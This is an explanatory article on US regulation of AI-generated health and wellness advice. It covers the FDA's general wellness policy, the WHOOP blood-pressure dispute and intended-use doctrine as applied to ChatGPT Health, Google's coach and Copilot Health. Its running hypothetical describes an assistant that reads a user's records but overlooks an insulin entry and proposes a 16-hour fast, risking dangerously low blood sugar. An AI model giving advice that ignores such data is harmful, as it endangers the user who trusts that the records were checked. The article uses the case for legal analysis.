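# Regulating AI-Generated Health and Wellness Advice Outside Medical-Device Rules

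## Health and wellness advice from AI assistants, and the laws it touches

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what users type. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. They answer questions on almost any subject, and health is among the most common. Users ask, for example, how to sleep better, whether a supplement is worth buying, or what to eat before a long run. Wellness advice is advice on diet, exercise, sleep, stress, supplements or habits that is not presented as the diagnosis or treatment of a disease.

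People have long gotten health and wellness advice from magazines, gyms and relatives, and governments have mostly left it alone. Unlike a magazine, an AI assistant responds to one person, and it can now use that person's blood tests and watch data. Medical-device law provides for examining health products before they go on sale, but whether it applies depends mostly on what the maker says the product is for. A company that offers its assistant for wellness and disclaims any medical use will usually stay outside that law. Most of the advice therefore reaches users without a regulator reviewing it, and any protection users have comes from other laws, which legislators wrote with other products in mind.

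### What companies offer

The main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 7 January 2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and wellness apps, including Apple Health, the food-logging app MyFitnessPal and the lab-testing service Function. They could then ask about a recent test result, prepare for a doctor's appointment, or get advice on diet and workouts. The announcement also describes Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a disclaimer whose legal weight is disputed. The initial waitlist excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

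OpenAI first offered health conversations in a separate space within ChatGPT, but people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, for example while planning meals or looking for recipes. So when the company opened the feature to all US adults on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT, it let the assistant use connected information in any conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity among the data the assistant may use. By default, ChatGPT asks permission each time before it uses these data, but users can choose to always allow access. In one screenshot, the assistant takes account of a missed workout and the user's latest activity data, and suggests 25 minutes of brisk walking after dinner.

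Executives repeated at the launch briefing that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The records used by Health in ChatGPT come from hospital systems that use Epic and Oracle Health electronic record software, and from Function and the clinic chain One Medical. In November OpenAI announced Mac and Android versions without a release date, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) still described the feature as restricted to the United States.

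When Health was a separate feature of ChatGPT, a regulator could in principle have imposed a duty on that feature. Now that Health is integrated throughout ChatGPT, a conversation about restaurants can depend on someone's medical history, and there is no obvious point at which to require a notice.

Google sells a similar service, the Google Health Coach, to people who wear its devices. The coach runs on the company's Gemini models and costs $9.99 a month as part of a subscription. It came out of preview on 19 May 2026, first for owners of Fitbit trackers and Pixel watches. It writes weekly exercise plans, comments on sleep and nutrition, and sends suggestions without being asked. Google tells customers that they can now have the team that surrounds a top performer, "a fitness trainer, medical expert, nutritionist, a sleep coach". In the United States the coach can also take in medical records.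 Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, gives the example of a user who asks how to improve their cholesterol. The coach summarises their lab results, points out notable values and trends, and adds personalised wellness information. A footnote to the post labels the coach as "for general wellness" and says it is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a medical condition. The label echoes a policy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which leaves many low-risk wellness products alone.

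Microsoft's version, Copilot Health, opened a waitlist in March 2026 and has since moved into preview for adult subscribers in the United States. *About Copilot Health* says users can ask what symptoms might mean and what lab results show, and it carries much the same disclaimer as the other two. The Copilot Health home page shows cards that the system generates from the user's data, including "a small action you could try this week". The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* counts Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, unveiled in January, among the rivals.

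### How many people ask, and about what

In January OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions, and by July its figure was more than 300 million. Microsoft's *Copilot Health* reports well over 50 million health questions a day across the company's consumer products. These are the companies' own counts, and they cover a broad range of health topics. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care, but some of those come from people trying to understand a medical bill or appeal an insurer's refusal to pay.

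Surveys give an independent check, at least for the United States. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, an increase of about 70% in two years. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The KFF and Pew figures cannot be combined into a trend because the questions differ.

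It is harder to establish how much of this is wellness advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which reports on a survey the nonprofit ran with Gallup in late 2025, found that 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms, so the two groups must overlap. A Pew survey reported by Good Morning America also found equal shares for medical advice and for diet and fitness information, at 20% each. Outside the United States, the best evidence is *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health's share of conversations ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. Fitness, lifestyle and coaching made up about 17% of the health conversations in India and Pakistan, and questions about symptoms made up a similar share in all four countries. None of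 these figures show a separate population of wellness users. The same people ask the same assistant about wellness and symptoms, which matters for laws that try to treat the two differently.

Some users act on the answers instead of seeing a doctor. In the West Health survey, 84% of recent users still saw a health-care provider, while 14% said they had skipped a visit because of what an AI tool told them. West Health estimates that roughly 14 million adults have skipped a visit for this reason. That seems inconsistent with its estimate that 66 million Americans have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about nine million.

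People also ask AI assistants about someone else's health. OpenAI estimates that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about another person's health care (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, 2026), but it did not explain how it identified these messages. A daughter who asks what her father should eat may have connected only her own records to the assistant.

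### Four kinds of health statement

The law treats what an assistant tells a user (its output) differently depending on the kind of statement. Statements about cholesterol can illustrate all four kinds.

General information concerns people at large: "Soluble fibre, found in oats and beans, can lower cholesterol." A personalised recommendation uses facts about a particular person to suggest what that person should do: "Your cholesterol has gone up since spring and you have stopped running, so try a brisk walk after dinner." A diagnosis identifies a disease in someone: "These results mean that you have an inherited cholesterol disorder." Treatment is a measure against a disease: "Take 20 milligrams of atorvastatin every evening to lower your cholesterol."

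In practice, advice is often harder to classify than these examples, because its wording doesn't settle the matter. A walk after dinner is wellness advice for a healthy person, but doctors also recommend it to people with type 2 diabetes, a disease in which the body no longer controls blood sugar properly, and for them it is arguably part of the treatment. A question phrased in general terms may also be about the person asking it. Someone who types "Can people with diabetes skip breakfast?" may be about to skip breakfast. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports that general information was the largest category in every country, from 28% of health conversations in Brazil to 49% in Nigeria, but some personal concerns were probably phrased as general questions. Google's cholesterol example is also hard to classify. Telling someone that a lab value is notable goes beyond general information,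 and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it amounts to diagnosis.

Connected data push answers from general information towards personalised recommendation. That is their selling point.

### Four bodies of law

Medical-device law regulates products, including software, that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for similar medical purposes, and it can require evidence of safety and performance before sale. Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from misleading or unfairly harming customers, so it governs what a company claims about its assistant. Privacy law controls how organisations collect, use and share personal information, with special rules for health data. Professional licensing law determines who may practise medicine, dietetics and similar occupations, and lets authorities act against anyone who does so without a licence.

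In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, state boards license health professionals, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general police deceptive and unfair business conduct. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the main medical-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds health-care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. Microsoft tells its users that HIPAA does not apply to most wellness products sold directly to consumers, and describes Copilot Health as such a product. In the European Union, member states' national authorities regulate devices together with private certifiers known as notified bodies. The device regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain and the Therapeutic Goods Administration in Australia.

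*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical-journal editorial, states that regulators typically treat purpose-built AI health tools as medical devices, while general-purpose platforms such as ChatGPT fall outside traditional regulatory frameworks. This is roughly right about device law, at least for now, but too sweeping about the law as a whole, because a company is liable for deceiving its customers or mishandling their data whatever its product is. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that one plaintiff's suit against OpenAI over medical advice combines claims of negligence, invasion of privacy, unfair competition and the unlicensed practice of medicine. Whether any of these laws covers the advice itself, rather than the advertising or the data, is much less certain.

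### The fasting plan

The later sections apply each legal test to one hypothetical case, the fasting plan. A user asks an AI assistant for help losing weight and gives it access to their smartwatch data and medical records. After reading the user's step counts, sleep times and recent lab results, the assistant proposes that they fast for 16 hours a day, eating only between noon and 8 p.m. It also proposes a walking schedule, starting with 20 minutes after dinner, and a daily supplement that any pharmacy sells without a prescription. The company that runs the assistant describes it as a wellness product and states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

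The plan comes in three versions, and its wording is identical in all of them.

In the healthy version the user has no known illness, and the records show none. In the diabetes version the user mentions in the chat that they have type 2 diabetes. Losing weight is a standard way to manage that disease, so a plan that looked like lifestyle coaching now looks a lot like treatment, even though the user asked only about weight. In the insulin version the user doesn't mention any illness, but the medication list in the connected records includes insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar whether or not the person has eaten. Someone who starts fasting for 16 hours without changing their dose can have a dangerous fall in blood sugar, leading to confusion, collapse or worse.

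The insulin version is the hardest of the three because the decisive fact is in the company's system but not in the conversation. The software either failed to retrieve the medication list or retrieved it and did not use it, and the user, who sees only the finished plan, cannot tell which. The user may well assume that an assistant with access to their records has checked them. Lack of consent does not explain the failure, because the assistant has already used the lab results and, in ChatGPT, for example, a single permission covers connected health information generally.

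Records can also mislead by listing medications a patient no longer takes. OpenAI warns users about this and asks them to correct such entries and to check important details against the original source. An assistant that refused every fasting plan to anyone with insulin on file would sometimes refuse people who stopped taking it years ago. Asking users whether they still take insulin would settle the matter and add only one message to the conversation.

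## General wellness: what United States device law leaves out

The FDA's first question about the fasting plan is whether the software behind it is a medical device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, devices include products intended for use against disease and products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. Read literally, the second category is broad enough to include treadmills, and perhaps an app that tells people to go for a walk. Congress narrowed the definition for wellness software in 2016, and the FDA also chooses not to enforce the law against many products that still meet the definition.

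### The exclusion in the statute

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, added section 520(o) to the statute, listing software functions that are not devices. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, paragraph (1)(B) excludes a software function if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it has nothing to do with diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating any disease or condition. A step counter with a daily goal meets both conditions, but an app that coaches people to exercise to control their diabetes meets only the first.

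Neither condition concerns risk, so software that meets both is outside device law even if it gives bad advice. The law firm Cooley's alert, *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance*, makes this point but dates the FDA's own low-risk requirement to 2019. That requirement predates the exclusion and was already in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2016), issued that July.

Congress let the FDA bring some excluded software back under device law. To do so, the agency must find that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order and take comments for at least 30 days. This power covers only software for patient records, for handling laboratory results and for supporting clinicians' decisions, not wellness software. A footnote in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section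 3060* (2019) describes the power as covering wellness software too, but the text of the statute does not support this. The FDA can regulate wellness software, such as a diet-coaching app, as a device only if it meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk category, which includes implanted pacemakers.

The exclusion applies to software functions, not to whole products. If a product combines a wellness function with a device function, the FDA cannot regulate the wellness function as a device, although it may consider how that function affects the device function. This works well for an app with a step counter on one screen and a heart-rhythm test on another, but less well for an AI assistant, because it is hard to say where one function stops when the same model suggests a walk and then discusses chest pain in the same chat.

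### Not a device, or a device the FDA leaves alone

The FDA explains its approach in guidance, which states its current thinking and binds neither the agency nor companies. It revised the 2016 guidance in September 2019 to reflect the Cures Act, and replaced it on 6 January 2026 with *General Wellness* (2026). Under this policy, a general wellness product is one that is intended only for general wellness use and presents a low risk to safety. The FDA does not intend to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is, whether it complies with the rules for devices.

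General wellness software falls into two legal categories. Software that encourages healthy living without any link to disease is not a device, because Congress took it out of the definition. Software that links healthy living to a disease, for example by promising that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, is still a device. The FDA reasoned in 2019 that such a claim relates to preventing or mitigating the disease, so the exclusion cannot apply. The agency instead uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it chooses not to apply rules that legally cover the product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* includes a table showing that hardware gets only enforcement discretion in either case.

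Users see no difference between a wellness product covered by the statutory exclusion and one covered by the FDA's enforcement discretion. In both cases, the company need not register the product, notify the FDA before selling it, follow the agency's labelling and manufacturing rules, or report injuries to the agency. The FDA can end enforcement discretion by rewriting its guidance, but only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

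United States device law leaves out wellness advice as well as record-keeping. In 2019 the FDA moved apps that "make dietary suggestions", plan meals or suggest exercise from its list of devices under enforcement discretion to its list of products that are not devices. The FDA had simple apps in mind, but its wording also describes an AI assistant that does far more, such as rewriting someone's diet every week based on their sleep data and blood tests.

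The FDA states that a product's inclusion in the policy "does not establish that it has been shown to be safe and/or effective". This is because the agency has not reviewed the product. The "for general wellness" label on Google's coach shows how Google classifies the coach, not how well it works.

### The two kinds of permitted claim

The FDA allows claims that mention no disease if they concern weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. A company may say that its product helps with weight-loss goals, tracks sleep trends, improves concentration or improves the flow of "qi", the life energy of traditional Chinese medicine. It may not claim to treat obesity, anorexia or an anxiety disorder. The FDA's general wellness policy does not require evidence for the permitted claims. Consumer protection law determines whether a company needs it.

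Disease-related claims face stricter limits. They can say that a healthy choice may help reduce the risk of a chronic disease or help people live well with one. The link between lifestyle and disease must be generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional organisations such as the American Heart Association. Heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes all qualify. The guidance gives the example of software that tracks calories and helps users manage a healthy eating plan, with the claim that a healthy weight and a balanced diet may help them live well with type 2 diabetes. This claim requires evidence that healthy eating helps, but not that the software improves anyone's diet.

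At the end of the guidance, the FDA turns these rules into three questions. Question A1 is whether the product has a use related to general health or a healthy activity, with claims that mention no disease. If so, the company goes straight to A3. If not, it goes to A2, where the product must relate general health to a disease for which the value of a healthy lifestyle is well accepted, and the claim must say that the healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. Under A3, the product must be low risk, meaning that it is not invasive, is not implanted and does not involve a hazardous technology such as lasers or radiation. The company should also consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type.

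The guidance thus sends every product to a risk question that the statute does not contain. The FDA's online tool follows the statute. In *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle*, a company whose software has no link to disease reaches the answer "likely not a device" before any mention of risk. Failing A3 would take such software out of the guidance but would not by itself make it a device.

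### Products that estimate body measurements

The new material in 2026 concerns products that use sensors, such as the optical sensor on the back of a watch, to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). The FDA may treat them as general wellness products if their output is solely for wellness and they meet six conditions. They must not be invasive or implanted, or involve a technology or intervention that is unsafe without specific controls. They must not be intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to replace an FDA-authorised device. They must not prompt or guide specific clinical action, and any values that look like clinical ones must be validated, for instance by the manufacturer's own tests.

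Three new examples show how these conditions apply. A wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure qualifies if its blood-pressure values are validated. A sensor for elite athletes that reports lactate and haemoglobin also qualifies if its values are validated. A glucose monitor that uses tiny needles does not qualify because the needles pierce the skin, even if its label warns people with diabetes not to use it.

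When a reading is outside the range for wellness use, a product may also tell users that seeing a health professional may help. The notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and it must not be part of continuing alerts meant to manage a disease. The law firm Covington asks how a company could tell users that a reading is out of range without implying that it is abnormal. It also sees a conflict in requiring companies to validate clinical-looking values while barring them from advertising those values as clinically accurate.

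### The WHOOP dispute

The new conditions follow a dispute between the FDA and WHOOP, a Boston company that makes a screenless fitness band. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature gives users a blood pressure estimate each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

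WHOOP told the FDA in meetings in May 2025 and a letter in June that its blood-pressure feature was not for diagnosis or treatment and that the wellness exclusion covered it. The agency disagreed in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, calling a blood-pressure estimate "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). It cited the design, which showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and WHOOP's website, which advertised "medical-grade" insights. It gave little weight to WHOOP's disclaimers because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension anyway.

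The FDA added that the product would fail the low-risk test even if it were a wellness product. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure. If their doctor then measured a high value, both might attribute it to nerves in the clinic, and treatment could come late or not at all. The FDA's argument concerns the consequences of wrong information rather than any harm from the band itself.

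In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), lawyers who write about the FDA, attacked the "inherent association" theory within days. They argue that blood oxygen and heart rate are just as closely tied to disease as blood pressure, yet companies had sold wellness monitors for both for years, and that the FDA had long judged such products by the claims made for them. On this reading of the law, the letter threatened a large part of the wellness market. Their objection is strong on consistency but weaker on risk, because if a wrong oxygen reading is also dangerous, that could equally be a reason to regulate oxygen monitors more closely.

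WHOOP kept the feature running, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. In September, FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) extended the agency's position to the whole industry, telling consumers that such wearables fall outside the wellness policy and "are not low risk". Less than four months later, the new guidance listed a blood-pressure wristband as an example of a low-risk wellness product. The statute had not changed, and the FDA had not asked for public comment beforehand. At the CES technology show that week, Commissioner Marty Makary said the old line between permitted and barred measurements "didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside", according to The Daily Upside's *Wearable Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules*.

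The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cited both the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling, and stated that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version. The result was narrower than the vindication that WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, claimed. The FDA did not accept WHOOP's argument that the exclusion applies, did not describe the changes, and limited the letter to this one product as modified.

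Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 text changed. Covington calls it "a notable course correction" on blood pressure. Troutman Pepper Locke agrees that the FDA changed its approach, but thinks the WHOOP product in the 2025 letter might still fail under the new text because of how the company described it. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* says the changes clarify existing policy and relax restrictions. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) says this was not a wholesale revision, noting that most examples are the same and that the FDA's public briefing lasted less than half an hour. Honigman also expects some frustration among companies that went through review, such as the maker of the Hilo Band, a cuffless blood-pressure monitor that the FDA cleared the same month it warned WHOOP. The Congressional Research Service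 (2026) uses the phrase "clarifies and somewhat expands".

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the revisions affected some products more than others. The FDA used to treat one kind of blood pressure measurement as "not low risk" and now treats the same kind as low risk. The text on products that measure nothing barely changed. An AI assistant that reads data from someone else's sensor falls between these two cases. Covington notes that the revisions do not directly address AI or chatbots, but thinks they may help companies argue that AI tools using wearable data are also wellness products.

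### No question about wrong advice

The FDA drafted its risk questions in January 2015 and finalized them in 2016. Its software examples at the time played music, logged workouts, recorded meals and reminded people to stay out of the sun. It made sense to ask whether products like these pierced the body, were implanted or used hazardous technology. Advice can hurt people without doing any of these, and none of the questions covers what happens if the advice is wrong.

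The third risk question in the main text of the FDA's 2026 guidance could arguably cover advice to fast for 16 hours, because it refers to an "intervention or technology" that may be unsafe without specific controls. But question A3, the version companies are meant to work through, mentions only technology, and the examples of unsafe products involve tanning lamps, lasers, electrical stimulation, implants and blood draws. In its example of an app that records workouts, the FDA accepts that inaccurate information is a risk, but not one that needs regulatory controls when the company makes no disease claims.

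The 2025 letter to WHOOP shows that the agency can treat false reassurance as a safety risk. The new guidance retains only one part of that reasoning, the requirement to validate clinical-looking values, and it applies to measurements. A company must have some evidence that a blood-pressure figure is right before showing it to a user, but it needs none for the advice its assistant bases on that figure.

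There is a reasonable case for leaving wrong advice out of device law. Diet books contain plenty of it, and an agency that treated every mistaken tip as a safety risk would have to review most of the wellness industry. FDA commissioner Makary made a version of this argument in January while discussing a companion policy on decision-support software. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes him on tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google: "we're not going to outrun that lion". The argument is persuasive for general information, but much less so for an assistant that has read a user's medication list and tells them what to do.

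### An assistant that will discuss any disease

The guidance also contradicts itself on diseases. It expressly allows companies to claim that a product may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. A few paragraphs later, the passage on body measurements lists features that disqualify a product if they appear in its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality", and the first is references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds. Taken literally, the list bars such claims. Cooley raises this conflict and hopes the FDA will fix it.

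The FDA probably meant the list to apply only to products that estimate body measurements, since otherwise its own examples about migraine, anxiety and diabetes would make no sense. Covington reads the list this way, and its position in the text supports that reading, although the sentence refers simply to "products".

The difference matters for AI assistants. A wellness app with fixed content can avoid naming diseases, but an assistant will discuss any disease the user brings up, so references to diseases are part of its functionality, whatever its maker advertises. On the broad reading, no general-purpose assistant could qualify as a general wellness product. On the narrow reading, an assistant without a sensor falls outside the list, but one that comes with a watch and estimates the wearer's blood pressure may not.

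Even on the narrow reading, the policy covers only products whose intended uses are limited to wellness. Microsoft tells people they can ask Copilot Health what symptoms might mean, which is hard to describe as only wellness. The company could argue that its wellness coaching is a separate function and that the exclusion applies to that function alone. If the rest of the assistant falls outside the policy, whether it is a device still depends on its intended use, which the FDA can infer from evidence beyond the company's advertising.

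### The fasting plan under A1 to A3

In the healthy version, the company claims only to support weight loss, so the answer to A1 is yes. Under A3, the software pierces nothing, implants nothing and uses no hazardous technology. The plan is within the guidance, and it is probably not a device at all because it is software with no link to disease. The guidance does not apply to dietary supplements, which have their own rules, but the assistant's suggestion to take one is still software output.

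The result for the diabetes version depends on whether the conversation counts or only the company's claims. If only the claims count, the result is the same as for the healthy version, because the company still mentions no disease. If the conversation counts too, the use relates to type 2 diabetes and the company has to go to A2. Weight control is a well-accepted part of living with that disease, but it is less clear that a daily 16-hour fast is. The plan would then fail because it never mentions diabetes and so uses neither required phrase. Adding "this may help you live well with type 2 diabetes" would bring the plan closer to qualifying but would not make it any safer.

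The insulin version passes as easily as the healthy one. Neither the company nor the user has mentioned a disease, so the answer to A1 is yes, and the answer under A3 does not change. The danger comes from a line in the medication list, which none of the three questions would lead anyone to check.

The FDA does have one argument that applies to all three versions, because the assistant read the user's laboratory results before it wrote the plan. Congress excluded software that stores or displays such results, but not software intended to interpret them. The company would therefore have to rely on the wellness exclusion, and the FDA could reply that software that interprets blood tests is related to disease. The company's best answer is that it used the results only to adjust a diet and a walking schedule. The guidance does not settle the point.

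Suppose the company fixes the insulin version by adding the warning the user needs: "Fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin. Talk to your doctor about your dose first." This warning names a clinical condition and prompts the user to seek a change in medical treatment, and both are on the list of disqualifying features. "Fasting is not suitable for everyone, and a health professional may be able to help" would avoid both. The FDA is unlikely to pursue a company for giving a clear safety warning, and on the narrow reading the list may not apply. But a cautious lawyer working from the text would have a reason to recommend the vaguer sentence.

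## Intended use: when a general-purpose assistant becomes a medical device

An assistant that falls outside the FDA's general wellness policy is not automatically a medical device, because the FDA would still have to show that the company behind it intends a medical use. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all deny that they intend diagnosis or treatment, so whether their assistants count as devices depends largely on how far the FDA has to accept a company's own account of its intent.

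### What counts as evidence of intent

Section 801.4 of the FDA's regulations (*Meaning of intended uses* in the current eCFR) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company or its representatives say in labels, advertisements, and other oral or written statements, from the product's design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for.

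When the FDA last revised this text, some companies wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. The agency refused, writing in the Federal Register (2021) that a maker could then escape regulation by leaving out claims or making false ones. It cited a long line of court decisions in support. One seller labelled imitation cocaine as incense and "not for drug use", but an appeals court treated the product as a drug, holding that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". A manufacturer of latex gloves also lost after denying that they were for medical procedures, although its only customer bought them for nothing else. The Supreme Court has not settled whether evidence beyond claims counts. In a tobacco case in 2000, the majority left the question open, while four dissenting justices would have accepted such evidence because the Act "does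 not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'".

These precedents fit AI assistants imperfectly. The incense and the gloves had hardly any use except the one the seller denied, whereas health care accounts for only a modest share of ChatGPT messages. Many of the cases also involve substances that act on the body however they are labeled. The FDA accepts that claims may matter more for a product such as honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. An assistant affects someone's health only through what it tells them and what they then do. But WHOOP's blood-pressure feature also only displayed information, and the FDA still relied on its design and on customers' actual use when it discounted the company's disclaimers in 2025.

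### What a company knows about its users

OpenAI publishes counts of the health questions people ask ChatGPT, so it cannot plausibly deny knowing that people ask them. It is harder to say whether that knowledge amounts to intent.

Before 2021, the regulation required a company that knew of an unapproved use of its device to supply labelling for that use. But doctors may use an authorised device in ways that the FDA has not reviewed, and manufacturers inevitably hear about it. The FDA deleted the requirement and added that it will not treat a company as intending a new use based solely on its knowledge that health-care providers use an authorised device for it. The agency generally leaves such decisions to doctors' judgement, so punishing the manufacturer for them would make little sense.

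*The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, published by the law firm Mintz in 2023, reads the proviso too broadly when it concludes that even a company that knows people get medical advice from its chatbot is not selling a device unless it is "somehow promoting or encouraging such use". The proviso covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, and it concerns use by health-care providers. A footnote in the Federal Register confirms that it does not extend to products that nobody yet lawfully sells for any medical use, so it does not protect a consumer assistant that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted from review.

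Even if the company loses the proviso, the FDA still has to prove intent. Under the general rule, known use *may* show intent, and the FDA has to persuade a court that in this case it does. In a 2001 case about people selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, a federal court said that buyers' intent is relevant only if it helps to show the seller's intent.

### One product, several functions

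Because the 2016 Act makes the FDA judge software function by function, one medical feature does not turn the rest of a product into a device. If a company has built a function but switched it off, the agency may leave that function out of its review of the rest of the software. The company must still obtain any necessary authorisation before switching it on.

An AI assistant has no such separation between functions. A company can call wellness coaching one function and symptom questions another, but that division exists mainly in its description of the product. If the FDA accepted that description, the company would decide where one function ends and the other begins. Otherwise, the agency would have to sort conversations by content, which it has never had to do for a device like a blood-pressure cuff.

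### The argument that ChatGPT Health is already a device

Martin and Peile (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center and a Harvard law student, think the FDA already has the authority it needs. They set out their case in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May, when ChatGPT Health was still a separate space within ChatGPT. It rests on four premises:

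1. Intent is objective, so OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle what the product is for.
2. A product's design is evidence of that intent.
3. People will predictably use ChatGPT Health to find out what is wrong with them, if only to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor.
4. OpenAI could build in safeguards against such use, so their absence is a design choice.

They conclude that diagnosis is an intended use of the product, and that one medical function is enough to give the FDA authority, even if another function only supports a healthy lifestyle.

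The claim that intent is objective is the safest part of the two students' argument. Mintz's contrary view, that without promotion there is no discernible intent to sell a chatbot for a medical purpose, is close to the position that the FDA rejected in 2021. A better objection is that the claim achieves little by itself, because it lets the FDA look behind a disclaimer that may turn out to be true. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026), in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, compared the terms of five AI providers and found that all five warn users against relying on the output. They describe a paradox in which companies stay outside device law by disclaiming medical advice while consumers use the products for diagnosis and treatment. But Google also tells customers that its coach gives them a team that includes a "medical expert", and Microsoft invites questions about symptoms. These statements are evidence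 of intent even on Mintz's narrower test, and they may be more useful to the FDA than anything in the students' argument.

The obvious objection to inferring a medical use from an assistant's design is that a system built to answer questions about everything is not designed for diagnosis. The FDA's examples of design features that indicate intended use are much more specific, such as a stent sized for a use other than the one its maker declares. Mintz argued in 2023 that chatbots simply gathered text from the internet, and presumed that developers did not train them to answer medical questions accurately. That presumption is weaker now that OpenAI has built HealthBench, a set of tests for the quality of health answers, and its assistant reads users' medical records. Mintz also wrote that a model specifically trained on medical texts to interpret patient-specific data would be a regulated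 device. Health in ChatGPT does interpret patient-specific data, so it has moved much closer to the kind of product that Mintz thought the FDA could regulate.

People will clearly seek diagnoses from general-purpose assistants, since many already ask them about symptoms. But people have also typed symptoms into search engines for decades, so if predictable use were enough to make a product a medical device, every search engine would be one. Martin and Peile reply that older sources such as WebMD did not tailor their answers to a user's health records. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns the product's design and does not strengthen the argument from predictable use.

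The students' remaining argument concerns safeguards. If ChatGPT Health does not stop people from seeking medical advice, they write, that is "an intentional feature of the product's design and composition". They point out that OpenAI's advertisements mention no safeguards, but that does not show the product has none. The larger problem is that failing to prevent a use is legally different from intending it, and the regulation imposes no general duty to prevent misuse. The students come close to conceding this when they call restrictive design a standard to which "we should hold" health chatbots, which is a proposal about what the law ought to require. The FDA's treatment of locked functions gives them some support, because the agency distinguishes between a function that a company has disabled and one that works. But the company built the locked function for a purpose, whereas a general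 model can discuss a cough without anyone having built a cough function.

The dispute depends on the safeguards premise, that any use a company fails to block becomes an intended use, which would make almost every chatbot a device. Without that premise, the FDA can weigh a disclaimer, which it may disregard, along with a general-purpose design and a foreseeable use, but the regulation makes none of these decisive. The essay's title therefore claims too much. The FDA could bring a credible case against a product that reads medical records and invites questions about symptoms, but it could also lose. The students say the FDA should bring such a case, but it doesn't have to, since it already declines to enforce the law against many wellness products that are legally devices.

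Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a related argument about language models that imitate therapists. These models take on a recognisable medical role, which makes it easier to base the argument on what they do.

### Whether instructions keep a model within the rules

The dispute over safeguards would matter less if companies could reliably stop a model from giving medical advice. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested the simplest method, telling the model not to.

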